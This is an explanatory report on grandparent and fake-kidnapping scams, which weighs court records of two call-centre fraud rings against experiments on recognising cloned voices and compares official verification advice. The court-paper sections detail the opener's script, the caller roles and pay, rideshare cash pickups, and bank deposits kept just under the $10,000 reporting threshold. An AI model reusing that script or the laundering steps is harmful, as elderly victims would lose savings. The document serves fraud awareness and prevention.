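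### When the relative really is missing

Deeanna Erickson and the boy in Indore were both missing when the criminals made contact, so the best defence, calling the person, was of no use. A family that already cannot reach someone learns nothing from another unanswered call, and it already fears what the criminal claims.

A missing-person appeal also gives criminals most of what they need: clear, recent photographs, often a private phone number, and sometimes a list of the clothes, scars and tattoos that could expose a fake. The FBI warns families who post such appeals that scammers may contact them with false information. The FBI's *Scammers Target Families Who Post Missing Persons on Social Media* describes criminals doing this by telephone, before they had good image tools. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American charity, has learned of more than 100 such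 scams against parents since 2020 and thinks there may be others that were not reported to it.

NCMEC says the criminals often use web crawlers, programs that search the internet and alert them to phrases such as "missing child". Police in Indore suspected a local accomplice because the call came only a day after the family's post, but an automated alert might also explain the speed.

Criminals often demand ransom without sending a picture. In August 2026 a man rang the father of a missing schoolgirl in Bhopal, said she was safe at a hotel and demanded 25,000 rupees to bring her back. The family told the police instead of paying. The girl was later found dead near her home. Free Press Journal also reports similar calls to the family of a missing woman in Satna district, and it reports no faked images in either case. Popular Science's *Scammers use AI-generated images of lost dogs to target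 pet owners* reports that scammers also demand money from owners of lost pets, sometimes using AI pictures made from the owners' own posts.

Fakes can also hinder the search for someone who may really have been kidnapped. Nancy Guthrie, the 84-year-old mother of the American television presenter Savannah Guthrie, disappeared from her home in the Tucson area around the start of February 2026. Her children publicly asked for proof that she was alive. Heith Janke, the FBI's chief in Phoenix, told reporters that because of AI "we can't just take a video and trust that that's proof of life" (Ortutay and White (2026), in *In the disappearance of Savannah Guthrie’s mom*). The police had not reported any deepfakes of her at that point. They had several ransom notes, as Michigan Public (2026) reported, and prosecutors had charged a California man who allegedly texted the family asking for bitcoin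 after following the case on television.

By July the FBI had dismissed some of the ransom notes as extortion attempts but was still evaluating others, according to Hutch Post's *FBI still investigating ransom notes sent in Nancy Guthrie case* (2026). In October Jennifer Coffindaffer, a former FBI agent, described four emails demanding bitcoin and a suspected AI image. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Nancy Guthrie Case Takes Disturbing Turn With an AI-Generated Image* (2026) omits "suspected". Coffindaffer's account is an opinion from outside the investigation.

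If a family trusts a fake picture, it may lose the ransom. But a family that has learned to look for odd proportions could also dismiss a genuine picture, because a real captive may be bruised, badly lit and thinner than in old photographs.

### What a picture proves, compared with a voice

| | Picture or short video | Voice on a telephone call | Live video call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed from public posts | One clear photograph, preferably more | A few seconds of clear speech | A photograph, plus speech if the captive is to talk in the relative's voice |
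| What the family has afterwards | The file, unless it was a timed message | Usually just a record of the call | Usually just a record of the call |
| Can it respond to a question? | No, but the criminal can make another picture | Yes with an actor or live conversion, no with a prepared clip | Yes with a live face swap, no with a prepared clip |

Many more people have a usable photograph online than a usable voice recording. Friends, schools and employers post pictures of people who post nothing themselves. One report said Brianna DeStefano's accounts held only pictures. If so, a criminal who got into them would have found ample material for a fake photograph but no recording from which to clone her voice.

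What evidence survives depends more on whether the criminal sends a file than on whether they fake a face or a voice. A recorded voice message stays on the phone just as a photograph does. TechRadar's *‘Do not blindly trust voice messages’* reports that criminals took about $1.27 million from a Hong Kong man with AI voice notes that imitated his father. An analyst could examine recordings like those, but messaging services usually compress files and strip out data about their origin, which makes them imperfect evidence.

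Families could once test a photograph by asking for a new one of the captive holding up three fingers or that day's newspaper, which a criminal with a single doctored picture couldn't supply. Criminals can now make that picture with an image model in about a minute. They would find it harder to answer a question about something only the relative would know, and the family code word the FBI suggests relies on the same idea.

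A live video call was once the obvious way for a doubtful parent to check such a claim. SCMP's *Deepfake warning is a timely wake-up call* reports a Hong Kong police warning that cheap tools can now swap faces in real time, so a caller who looks like a relative may be someone else. An impostor could hold up any number of fingers on request, but would still lack a relative's knowledge of the family.

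## Grandparent-scam call centres described in court papers

Neither Sharon Brightwell nor Gary Schildhorn is reported to have learned who was crying on the phone. Prosecutors in two American cases know far more about the callers they charged, because police raided the callers' offices in one case and investigators read their messages in the other. One group worked around Montreal and the other in the Dominican Republic. In both, some staff played the grandchild and others played the lawyer. Prosecutors describe both operations in detail but don't mention cloned voices.

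### The two prosecutions and where they stand

A federal grand jury in Vermont indicted 25 Canadians on 20 February 2025, and police in Canada arrested 23 of them on 4 March. *25 Canadian nationals charged in Vermont* (2025), the prosecutors' announcement as republished by the IRS, whose investigators worked on the case, puts the losses at more than $21 million. The victims were elderly people in over 40 states. The calls went on from the summer of 2021 to 4 June 2024, when Canadian police raided several call centres and found many of the defendants on the phone to people in Virginia.

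Only one of the 25 defendants is known to have pleaded guilty. Jimmy Ylimaki, who played the lawyer, fled to Costa Rica and then to Nicaragua after reading up on extradition from there, according to Donoghue's *Grandparent scam arraignment for first defendant*. He pleaded not guilty in a Vermont court in March 2026 but had changed his plea by 28 October, according to Lapierre's *Montreal grandparent scammer who fled to Central America pleads guilty* (2026). In March, the other defendants were still facing extradition from Canada. They include the alleged leader, Gareth West, whom Canadian police arrested in July 2025, according to Global News.

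Seven more Canadians face charges in the Vermont case under a second indictment, and police arrested all seven on 7 May 2026, according to the IRS's *Seven additional Canadian nationals charged in connection with nationwide multimillion-dollar “grandparent scam”* (2026). They and nine people charged earlier bring the total charged to 41. One of the nine, Otmane Khalladi of Miami, allegedly helped to launder the money. He missed a court hearing in December 2024, and Mexico later sent him back, according to the IRS's *Miami man charged in connection with grandparent scam and failure to appear* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty.

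The Massachusetts case is smaller and further along in the courts. In August 2025 prosecutors announced charges against 13 people over call centres in the Dominican Republic. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Thirteen Individuals Charged for Operating Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme* reports more than 400 known victims, whose average age was 84, and losses of more than $5 million. By 17 July 2026 four defendants had pleaded guilty, including Oscar Manuel Castanos Garcia, who ran the operation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operators of Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme Plead Guilty*. Luis German Santos Burgos, who ran another Dominican call centre and sometimes shared couriers with him, had received a four-year prison sentence. Gerardo Heriberto Nuñez Nuñez, accused of moving the money, had agreed to plead guilty. Five others were in custody and two were at large.

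Most of what follows about the Dominican group comes from a 28-page affidavit by FBI agent Terrence Dupont, which accompanies the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government’s Motion for Detention* (2025). Dupont had the contents of the defendants' phones and iCloud accounts, police reports, and bank and rideshare company records. His claims about the defendants who have not pleaded guilty are still allegations.

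### From a list of names to a fake lawyer

Castanos Garcia's call centres were mostly ordinary houses in Santiago de los Caballeros and Puerto Plata, fitted out with rows of desks, phones and computers. The managers bought lists of elderly Americans from people who had found them on the dark web, and sorted the lists by region in commercial telemarketing software. After uploading a spreadsheet for New Hampshire and Maine, Castanos Garcia messaged his staff "Carne fresca" ("fresh meat").

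Police in Quebec seized hundreds of such lists. Prosecutors filed one page with the court, which Donoghue says listed 34 people in Vermont with their addresses, ages, telephone numbers and estimated incomes. The highest estimated income was at least $300,000 a year, for a 78-year-old in Killington. If the other lists were as long, the Montreal group had at least 6,800 names.

Both groups made their calls appear to come from the United States. The Dominican callers did this with internet telephony. The Montreal callers also frequently changed numbers by swapping SIM cards, according to NBC10 Boston's *$21M stolen from hundreds of US retirees in ‘grandparent scam,' prosecutors say*.

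The first caller, known as the opener, played the grandchild. Dupont reproduces photographs of the script that the Dominican openers typically followed. The opener greets the grandparent, waits for an answer and says he is "your oldest" grandson. He says he travelled to another state for a friend's funeral, drank two glasses of wine in a farewell toast, and then crashed into a woman who ran a red light. A breath test showed he was over the limit. He says that he is ashamed and has only one five-minute phone call, and he asks the grandparent to keep the matter between them. Then he names his public defender and asks for help with bail.

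In the story, the grandson has done something wrong, which explains the arrest, but he was mourning a friend and the other driver caused the crash, so a grandparent need not be angry with him. He is allowed only a short call, so he can't stay on the line. The toast at the funeral accounts for his drinking, in case a relative objects, as Schildhorn did, that he would never drink and drive.

The second caller, the closer, played the lawyer and arranged the payment. In Montreal the closer often told victims that a "gag order" barred them from telling anyone about the arrest. The closers gave false names and sometimes reused them, according to the IRS's *Canadian man detained in connection with “grandparent scam” indictment* (2026). That would explain why so many strangers told Schildhorn that they too had heard from Barry Goldstein. Prosecutors also say the callers refined their script over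 time.

Dupont includes a picture of a scoreboard listing each day's takings and the openers and closers who brought them in. One copy of the script has a reminder at the top that it's the caller's own money and every call counts. A victim who paid once could expect another call, sometimes two or three. The callers would claim there had been a mix-up, or that a pregnant woman had lost her baby in the crash. Brightwell heard the second story in July 2025, though nothing published connects her call with this group.

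### Collecting the cash

The callers were abroad and wanted cash, so they needed people in the United States to collect it. In the Montreal scheme, a man posing as a bail bondsman usually came to the victim's door. Where the group had nobody nearby, it used ride-hailing services or had victims post the money to empty houses it had found on property websites.

The Dominican group mostly sent rideshare drivers who did not know what they were carrying. A courier, or "runner", ordered a car to the victim's address and told the driver to collect some documents from his grandmother. The driver then brought the package to the runner, who counted the cash on video for his bosses. Sometimes a driver also took the victim to the bank. Dupont's affidavit gives most of the pay:

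| Role | Work | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Opener | Plays the grandchild | A percentage of each success |
| Closer | Plays the lawyer and arranges the handover | A percentage of each success |
| Runner | Orders the car, collects and counts the cash | About 15% of the cash |
| Rideshare driver | Carries the package | The fare, sometimes a tip |
| Money transmitter | Gets the money to the Dominican Republic | 8% of the sum |

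If a grandmother handed over $10,000, the runner would keep about $1,500. If the transmitter then took 8% of the rest, the managers and the two callers would share about $7,800. These figures are only a guide, since Dupont doesn't give the callers' percentages or the order in which people took their cuts.

Nuñez Nuñez allegedly supplied the group with American bank accounts in the names of businesses, one of them a supposed wholesaler of vaping products. The runners deposited cash in these accounts, typically $7,000 to $9,500 at a time, to stay below the $10,000 at which banks must report cash transactions. They also handed cash to his nephew in New York, including $189,250 on one occasion in January 2023. Nuñez Nuñez then paid out the equivalent in the Dominican Republic. Judging from the messages alone, about $3.4 million went through these two routes between October 2022 and May 2023.

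The group's use of Uber for collections exposed it. WAMC's *Mass. DOJ officials announce break up of international call center scam* (2025) reports that Uber noticed the suspicious rides and contacted federal investigators. Each pickup left an account name, two addresses and a time, which are easier to trace than the false number and remembered voice that a victim has after the call.

Arresting runners did little to stop the calls. Police in California arrested Manuel Nicolas Rivera Cueto in April 2023, but he went on collecting money. In May 2024 he told officers that he needed the money and knew it came from old people who thought their grandchildren were in trouble. Police arrested him again in January 2025 over a package containing $9,600.

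### Strangers' voices were enough

Dupont's affidavit does not mention AI or voice cloning, and neither do the Vermont prosecutors' announcements or NBC's account of the indictment. The AI Incident Database nevertheless files a Boston.com article, *25 Canadians charged in Vermont in connection with ‘grandparent scam’* (2025), under a heading that says the ring "Allegedly Used AI Voice Cloning". The Massachusetts case could be misread in a similar way. US Attorney Leah Foley said at the press conference that such crimes are hard to detect, "especially with the new addition of AI", but she was making a general appeal to victims to come forward.

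The Dominican group's methods also make cloning unlikely. A caller who introduces himself as "your oldest" grandson probably doesn't know the grandson's name, and without a name he could hardly have found a recording. The lists in the Vermont case would have helped the callers choose rich and elderly people, but prosecutors mention no details about grandchildren in them. Finding a grandchild and a recording for every name would have been a lot of work when most people would presumably hang up.

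The opener's script is about 200 words long and takes well over a minute to read aloud. That is more than three times as much as Schildhorn remembered hearing from "Brett", so these callers could evidently stay in character for some time. More than 400 people lost an average of about $12,500 each.

In another prosecution, in Rhode Island, members of a group that targeted at least nine elderly people allegedly posed briefly as the relative, "sounding upset or ill to disguise their voice", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Two in "Grandparent Scam"*. An earlier group, also using car-accident stories and couriers, took over $3 million from hundreds of Americans between August 2020 and May 2021, before cheap voice cloning was available, according to the U.S. Secret Service (2025).

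Police in Dezhou, in eastern China, say that criminals posing as grandchildren usually ring several times before they ask for anything, according to Huanqiu's *一声“奶奶救我”!骗走老人全部积蓄……*, a Chinese news report on a woman who lost 20,000 yuan (about $2,800). They call the target grandma or grandpa and ask whether she is alone. If she thinks the voice sounds wrong, they blame a cold. When the "grandson" finally rings in tears, she is sure it is him because she recognises the voice from the impostor's earlier calls that week or month.

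Families who are sure they recognised a relative's voice often take that as a sign of AI. In CTV News' *AI suspected in new grandparent scams in Montreal*, Bruno Aiezza of Montreal said the supposed grandson who called his mother pronounced the name Giordano so exactly that "It had to have been AI". His case is stronger than most because the caller knew the name. *Her grandson's voice said he was under arrest* describes an Ontario woman who agreed to pay $9,000 in 2021. She was certain she was speaking to her grandson, although the voice sounded slightly different. Her family also wonders whether the caller used AI.

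As in the kidnapping cases, a victim's certainty about the voice does not prove that it was cloned. The court papers can't show how often human impersonators produce such certainty, because prosecutors report how many people paid, not how many were sure they recognised the voice. Some victims may have had doubts but paid in case the grandchild really was in jail.

### How much the silence of prosecutors proves

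Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money by deception and the use of electronic communications to carry it out. A caller who pretends to be a grandson is deceiving the grandparent whether or not software alters his voice. Prosecutors therefore don't need to prove that he used voice cloning, and could leave it out of court papers even if they knew about it.

Voice cloning seems unlikely in the Massachusetts case. Dupont describes the telemarketing software, internet telephony, scripts and scoreboard, and he would have had good reason to mention a voice-cloning program if he had found one. However, he warns that he has not set out everything he knows. The Vermont announcements don't mention AI either, but this is weaker evidence because they are short summaries.

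Most of Dupont's evidence comes from September 2022 to May 2023, when voice cloning was only starting to become cheap. The Montreal callers worked until June 2024, when the tools were easy to get. If they still used only actors, they presumably saw little reason to switch. But neither case can show what call centres were doing in 2026.

These groups also may not be typical. Police tend to catch criminals who send couriers to people's homes, because the pickups leave records. A small group that clones voices and takes payment in cryptocurrency might be much harder to find, and so might not appear in the court papers.

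### The search for a proven clone

There seems to be no widely reported case, up to December 2026, in which police or a court established from seized software, a recording or a confession that scammers had cloned a relative's voice. A less publicised case may well exist, since many of these prosecutions are local and get little coverage abroad.

The closest case is from Huangshi, in central China, in 2025. Huanqiu's *“耳听为虚” AI拟声骗局已让多名老人上当受骗* reports that three grandmothers each gave 20,000 yuan to the same courier on one day in April. All three said they had heard their own grandson, and the headline attributes the deception to AI voice imitation. While collecting the money from one of them, the courier, a man named Wu, called the "grandson" again so that she could hear the voice.

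A court sentenced Wu to two years and one month in prison and fined him 15,000 yuan. A judge explained that Wu was an accomplice because he had knowingly collected the proceeds of fraud. The court didn't have to decide how the voices were made to reach that verdict. The grandmothers' agreement is also weak evidence of how they were made, because each was identifying a different grandson and one actor could have played all three.

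In a similar case in Jinan, police did catch the caller. An 87-year-old woman had handed over 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, after someone imitating her grandson rang her landline and said he had injured a classmate. When she reported it, the caller was expecting another 300,000 yuan that afternoon. Police waited near her home and arrested two friends who had flown in from Yunnan, according to Huanqiu's *给人“装孙子”,济南警方:已抓获*. One had played the grandson, and the other had collected the cash while posing as a relative of the injured boy. Both confessed, and the police account of their method does not mention voice software.

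British investigators have reported evidence of voice cloning in organised telephone fraud, but the criminals copied the victims' own voices, not those of relatives. Friends Against Scams' *New AI voice cloning scam to look out for* describes findings by National Trading Standards, a consumer protection body, that criminals used the cloned voices to set up direct debits without permission. They first rang people with a fake lifestyle survey to collect personal details. A survey call would also be an easy way to record the victim's voice.

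## Experiments on whether listeners can recognise a cloned voice

The Dominican call centres took money from more than 400 people, apparently without cloning anyone's voice. A cloned voice might convince many more of the people who answer. Researchers can measure this because, unlike the police, they know which voices are clones.

Researchers have asked listeners whether two recordings come from the same person, and whether a recording is of a human at all. A clone may sound perfectly human but not like the person it imitates, or it may sound like that person but slightly mechanical. A parent who gets a distress call decides whose voice it is almost without noticing, and may never think to ask whether it is human.

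### Is this the same person?

The best-known experiment is reported in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). Hany Farid is the Berkeley scientist who had doubted in 2023 that software could produce the crying Jennifer DeStefano heard. The team cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs' instant cloning tool, using two recorded answers from each. Then 304 listeners, who were not told that some of the voices were artificial, heard pairs of short clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both.

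The typical listener judged the voices to be the same person's in 83% of the pairs that combined a real clip with a clone of that speaker. Listeners accepted only 11% of the pairs with two different people, even though software had matched each speaker with a similar voice, so they weren't simply saying yes to everything. The clones were still imperfect, since 59% of listeners accepted every real pair they heard but only 27% accepted every pair with a clone.

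*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) reports a much larger test, in which 1,290 listeners made 124,876 judgments about 100 American public figures. The test used a different commercial cloning system and longer clips, averaging about 12 seconds. In 78% of the judgments, the listener did not pick the speaker's name from a list of four, so most of the voices were effectively unfamiliar.

| What listeners compared with a real recording | Barrington and colleagues: "same person" (median listener) | Tang and Groh: "same person" (average) |
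|---|---|---|
| Another real recording of the same person | 100% | 69% |
| A clone of the same person | 83% | 59% |
| A real recording of someone else | 11% | 26% |

The two experiments differ most on real voices. Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded their own clips, probably in one sitting, so both clips in a pair would have had the same microphone and room. Tang and Groh paired recordings from different interviews and podcasts, and people sound different from one occasion to the next. When both clips came from a single recording, Tang and Groh's listeners accepted 91% as the same person. A daughter calling from a strange phone after an accident is closer to the case of separate recordings. Tang and Groh's listeners rejected the real person 31% of the time, so a voice that sounds wrong does not reliably indicate a scam.

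It is unclear whether some relatives are easier to impersonate than others. Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study said "same person" more often for men's voices than for women's, but *Listeners are biased towards voices of young speakers and female speakers* reports the opposite.

### Is this a real recording?

Barrington and colleagues asked a separate group of 300 people whether voices were real or artificial. These listeners heard two real and two artificial examples, then judged one clip at a time. They correctly identified 61% of the clones but also called 33% of the real voices artificial. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) wrongly describes the two groups as the same listeners, which would suggest that people often matched a clone to its speaker while knowing it was fake. The experiment can't show this because different people did the two tasks.

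Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found even less ability to tell clones from people. Fifty British listeners heard 40 real voices and 40 clones, each reading one sentence, and called 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones human. Lavan and colleagues summarise this with d′, a measure that separates the ability to hear a difference from a general habit of answering "human":

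d′ = z(share of real voices called human) − z(share of clones called human)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who can't hear any difference scores 0. These listeners averaged 0.10, which was not reliably above 0. Another group of 50 scored 1.30 with artificial voices that didn't copy anybody.

The second group heard the same recordings of real voices as the first group but called only 81% of them human. People are therefore less likely to call a real voice human when the fakes they hear with it are convincing. In a third experiment, which mixed all the voices, listeners called 72% of the real voices and 70% of the clones human.

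The two teams' results may differ because they prepared the sound differently. Lavan and colleagues cloned each voice from about four minutes of speech and removed breaths and background noise from both the real and cloned clips. Barrington and colleagues left such sounds in. Every listener correctly classified six of their clips, all of which were real and had audible background noise, mouth clicks and "ums".

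*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest test of whether listeners can recognise a cloned voice, an online game in which 1,768 players judged speech from 138 systems. Most of that speech would not have imitated anyone the player knew.

| Experiment | Listeners | Artificial voices correctly called artificial | Real voices wrongly called artificial |
|---|---|---|---|
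| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 61% | 33% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices only | 50 | 42% | 38% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones in the experiment that mixed all voices | 50 | 30% | 28% |
| Müller and Choong, all systems | 1,768 | 71% | 36% |
| Müller and Choong, commercial systems | Same players | 61% | 36% |

The right-hand column is essential because a listener who called every voice artificial would catch every clone. In a 2021 version of the game, players wrongly rejected 27% of real voices, while their success with fakes was almost the same as in 2026. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of speech in general. They may be right, but the real recordings seem to have come from different collections in the two years, so differences between the clips could explain some of the change. Müller is also affiliated with the voice-cloning company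 Resemble AI.

Training helps listeners a little at best. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, found that listeners spotted 73% of fakes, and that hearing examples first improved their detection only slightly. Müller and Choong's players learned the right answer after every clip, and their accuracy rose from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after more than 15. According to *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to artificial voices but did not help them tell those voices from real ones.

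Listening for longer has mixed effects. Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study were better at spotting fakes in longer clips and in unscripted speech, so the team suggests drawing a caller into conversation with open-ended questions. The team did not test this advice, because all its clones spoke from transcripts. In the other task, longer clips made listeners more likely to answer "same person". A parent who keeps a clone talking might therefore notice that it is artificial, or might become more convinced that it is their child.

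### How much hearing "her voice" should change the odds

Suppose a mother answers the phone and recognises her daughter. How much more likely should she think it is that the caller really is her daughter? The likelihood ratio gives the answer by comparing how often she would recognise the voice in each case:

LR = P(she recognises the voice, if it is her daughter) ÷ P(she recognises the voice, if it is not)

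She then multiplies her earlier odds by this ratio. Barrington and colleagues' medians can serve as rough probabilities. If every impostor were a similar-sounding stranger without software, the ratio would be 1.00 ÷ 0.111, or about 9. A mother who had thought the call as likely to be genuine as fake would then have odds of 9 to 1, a 90% chance that it is her daughter. If every impostor used a clone, the ratio would be 1.00 ÷ 0.833, or 1.2, and the chance would rise only from 50% to 55%, because she would also recognise the clone about five times in six.

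In practice she doesn't know which kind of impostor she might be dealing with. If a share c of fake calls use a clone, the ratio becomes:

LR = 1.00 ÷ [0.111 × (1 − c) + 0.833 × c]

Tang and Groh's figures give a similar formula, with 0.69 on top and 0.26 and 0.59 below.

| Share of fake calls that use a clone | LR, Barrington and colleagues | Chance it is her, from 50% | LR, Tang and Groh | Chance it is her, from 50% |
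|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 90% | 2.7 | 73% |
| 10% | 5.5 | 85% | 2.4 | 70% |
| 50% | 2.1 | 68% | 1.6 | 62% |
| All | 1.2 | 55% | 1.2 | 54% |

The experiments disagree about how well people reject strangers, but they agree almost exactly about clones.

Even odds that a ransom call is genuine is a generous starting assumption. If only one call in 100 were genuine, a likelihood ratio of 9 would raise the chance from 1% to about 8%. So recognising a voice was weaker evidence than it felt, even before voice cloning.

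The same numbers can help estimate whether a voice that a victim recognised was a clone or an actor. On Barrington and colleagues' figures, a victim is 7.5 times as likely to recognise the voice if it is a clone as if it is an actor's (0.833 ÷ 0.111). On Tang and Groh's, the ratio is 2.3. But cloning requires research on each family, so calls with actors may be far more common. If criminals made 100 calls with an actor for each call with a clone, a voice that the victim recognised would still be 13 times as likely to be an actor's as a clone's, even using the higher ratio.

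A listener's feeling that a voice is artificial is also weak evidence that it is cloned. In Barrington and colleagues' experiment, listeners thought 61% of clones and 33% of real voices sounded artificial. If a clone and a real voice had seemed equally likely beforehand, that impression would raise the chance of a clone from 50% to 65%.

### People who know the speaker

These figures come mainly from people judging strangers' voices soon after hearing the real voice. A mother has to rely on memory, but she has heard her child's voice for decades. People are good at recognising the real voices of those they know, and *Representations of personally-familiar voices are better resolved in the brain* (Kanber, Lally and colleagues, 2025) found that the brain also distinguishes such voices more clearly. This should help a parent reject both strangers and poor clones, which would raise the likelihood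 ratio. There is no good measurement of how much it helps against a modern clone.

The closest experiment to a test with relatives' voices used the cloned voice of a professor the participants knew. They correctly identified the clone in only 37% of cases, according to Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), who describe this earlier experiment by Barnekow and colleagues in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*. That figure doesn't show how well participants could tell the clone from the professor unless we also know how often they mistook the professor's real voice for a clone. A professor's voice is also much less familiar than a family member's.

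Other studies suggest that people who know a voice notice differences in its clone. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* (Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan, 2025), 47 people rated recordings and clones of their own voice and a friend's. They found the clones less trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings, or at best similar, whereas strangers tended to prefer the clones. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (Kuch, van Lier and colleagues, 2026), 65 followers of online content creators heard an animated character speak in a creator's cloned voice. Many recognised the voice but remarked on differences from the original. Neither team asked listeners to decide whether a voice was genuine, and Kuch and colleagues caution that relatives and close friends may react differently.

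Only one experiment closely resembles the crime. In *You Creep! It Really Worked!*, Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues (2025) recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends and simulated scam calls that used a cloned familiar voice and appeared to come from a trusted number. They found that this combination was highly effective at persuading people to do what the caller asked. Participants thought it would work especially well in a family emergency. Seven pairs are too few to give a useful success rate, and the familiar number may have influenced people as much as the voice did.

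### Crying, fear and telephone sound

The speakers answered prompts in Barrington and colleagues' experiment, read a passage about rainbows in Lavan and colleagues', and chatted in interviews in Tang and Groh's. None of these experiments tested whether people can recognise a sobbing or screaming relative, or a clone of one. Since crying helps a stranger pass for a relative, the 11% in Barrington and colleagues' experiment may be too low for a distress call. It could also be too high, because their software chose similar voices, while a gang has to use an actor from among its own members.

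*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest test of emotional delivery. In it, 22 people heard the openings of bank, tax, lottery and prize scams in calm and urgent versions, half read by people and half by generic AI voices. Listeners were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This does not show that people in general do worse than chance, because there were only two human speakers, who read "ums" and pauses from a script, and most listeners judged five of their eight clips to be AI. An urgent call from a supposed bank also differs greatly from a call from a crying child.

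Studies of distraction and emotion have used even milder conditions. Gohsen and colleagues had 30 people judge newsreaders' voices while doing an easy memory task. The task did not generally make them worse at spotting clones, and watching related news footage while listening improved their results. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, showed 47 people pleasant or unpleasant pictures before each clip and found no overall effect on detection. Participants scored below chance on fully synthetic speech, but they had to mark the suspicious stretches, so someone who marked one odd second in a ten-second fake would have been scored as missing most of it.

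Listening tests cannot reproduce the fear of a real scam call, because no ethical experiment can make a mother believe that kidnappers have her child. That fear could make her listen less carefully or keep her from acting on her doubts. The tests also don't measure whether a parent would pay without being convinced, which may happen. Los Angeles police sergeant O.C. Smith negotiated without recognising the voice at all.

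The experiments also don't show how a phone line affects recognition. Barrington and colleagues used audio sampled 44,000 times a second, which is far more detailed than a phone call. Tang and Groh generated their clones at 16,000 samples a second, which captures frequencies up to 8,000 hertz and is close to a good mobile connection, but they didn't send them through a phone network. Sharevski and colleagues used phone calls but didn't measure the line's effect. A poor line should make the real person harder to recognise, as well as hiding flaws in a clone.

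### Older listeners

Barrington and colleagues found no effect of age among listeners aged 18 to 77, though their average age was 35. Müller and Choong found no trend either, but only among people aged 18 to 49. In the 2021 version of their game, older players did worse. *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function* also reports that middle-aged and older adults were worse than younger ones at identifying AI speech, even when they understood every word. People who were better at hearing emotion in the melody and rhythm of speech were also better at identifying AI speech, and differences in hearing did not explain the results.

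There is little evidence about the usual targets of grandparent scams. Only 6 of the 1,258 listeners who gave Tang and Groh their details said they were 65 or over, while the average age of the known victims in the Massachusetts case was 84. An 84-year-old might be worse than a student at noticing an artificial voice but better at recognising her own grandson, and no experiment described here tests both abilities.

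### Automatic detectors

Software does better than people on clean recordings. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time, and their players 68.7%. They state in their abstract that the detector's accuracy stayed above 94.5% in all conditions, but in their own breakdown it caught only 84% of fakes from systems that work like VALL-E. Detectors also tend to do worse on cloning systems that were not in their training data.

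Changes in emotion can also mislead detection software. In *Too Emotional to Be Fake?*, Chen and Koppisetti (2026) tested seven detectors on speech whose emotion changed partway through an utterance. The change raised a detector's rate of missed fakes by up to 25 percentage points on some recordings, and the rate of false alarms about real speakers by up to 24 points on others. A caller who moves from sobbing to whispering could cause either error. Both researchers work for the detection company Reality Defender.

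None of these tests measured a detector's accuracy on telephone audio, so 94.5% is not a fair estimate of how well a detector would do on a distress call. Barrington and colleagues add that most detection tools analyse recordings afterwards, and that checking calls as they happen would raise privacy problems.

Even if a detector were right about 94.5% of both real and cloned voices on the phone, most of its warnings would be false if only one call in 1,000 used a clone. In 1,000 calls, it would probably catch the clone but would also flag about 55 real callers, and a family might soon ignore the warnings. It would be more useful on calls that already included a demand for money, because a much larger share of those calls are fraudulent.

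## The advised checks, and how each would have worked in the reported cases

Neither parents nor software can reliably detect a cloned voice, so most official advice is about checking the caller's story some other way. Paul Benda told the Senate Aging Committee in July 2026, on behalf of the American Bankers Association, that people should change how they decide, so that "a convincing voice or video cannot by itself trigger a payment" (*Testimony of Paul Benda*, 2026).

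### Who advises what

The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), issued on 3 December as alert I-120324-PSA, tells families to agree on a secret word, listen closely to a caller's tone and choice of words, and limit the recordings of themselves that strangers can find. It also advises people to hang up and call back, but only when the caller claims to be from a bank or another organisation. The FBI's notice of 5 December 2025 on altered pictures filled that gap by telling families always to try to contact their relative before considering a ransom. It also repeated the advice about a secret word, as did the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) two weeks later, which concerns criminals who pose as officials and sometimes approach the officials' own relatives.

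The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has put more emphasis on checking by phone. In an August 2023 leaflet, the FTC (2023) tells people to look up the relative's number themselves and to call another family member. Its November 2026 alert, "Grandpa, I need your help!", gives similar advice and warns of faked video, according to CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026). CyberSec24 also recommends a safe word, but as its own tip, not the FTC's. News coverage of the June 2026 warning gave much of the same advice, telling people to verify through known channels, distrust urgency, post less and report quickly.

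| Check | FBI, December 2024 | FBI, 5 December 2025 | FTC, November 2026, via CyberSec24 | Benda, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the relative yourself | Only banks and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call another relative | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Code word | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Private question | No | No | Not as proof | Yes |
| Listen or look for flaws | Yes | In pictures | No | As a minor clue |
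| Post less | Yes | No | No | No |

None of these lists includes location sharing, although it would have suited several of the reported cases.

### Calling the relative back

Caller ID spoofing can make a criminal's call display a daughter's number, but it doesn't redirect calls made to that number, so if her mother dials it, the daughter's own phone rings. The number on the screen is weak evidence of who is calling. In a survey that Benda cites, two banks found that 40% of the calls that seemed to come from their numbers were spoofed.

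The number used to check the story has to come from the family's own contacts. Gary Schildhorn made two calls that must have felt like checks, one to the court and one to the lawyer, but the criminals had given him both numbers. In the ConsumerAffairs article *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, Huffman (2026) treats a message through an app the family already uses as being as good as a call.

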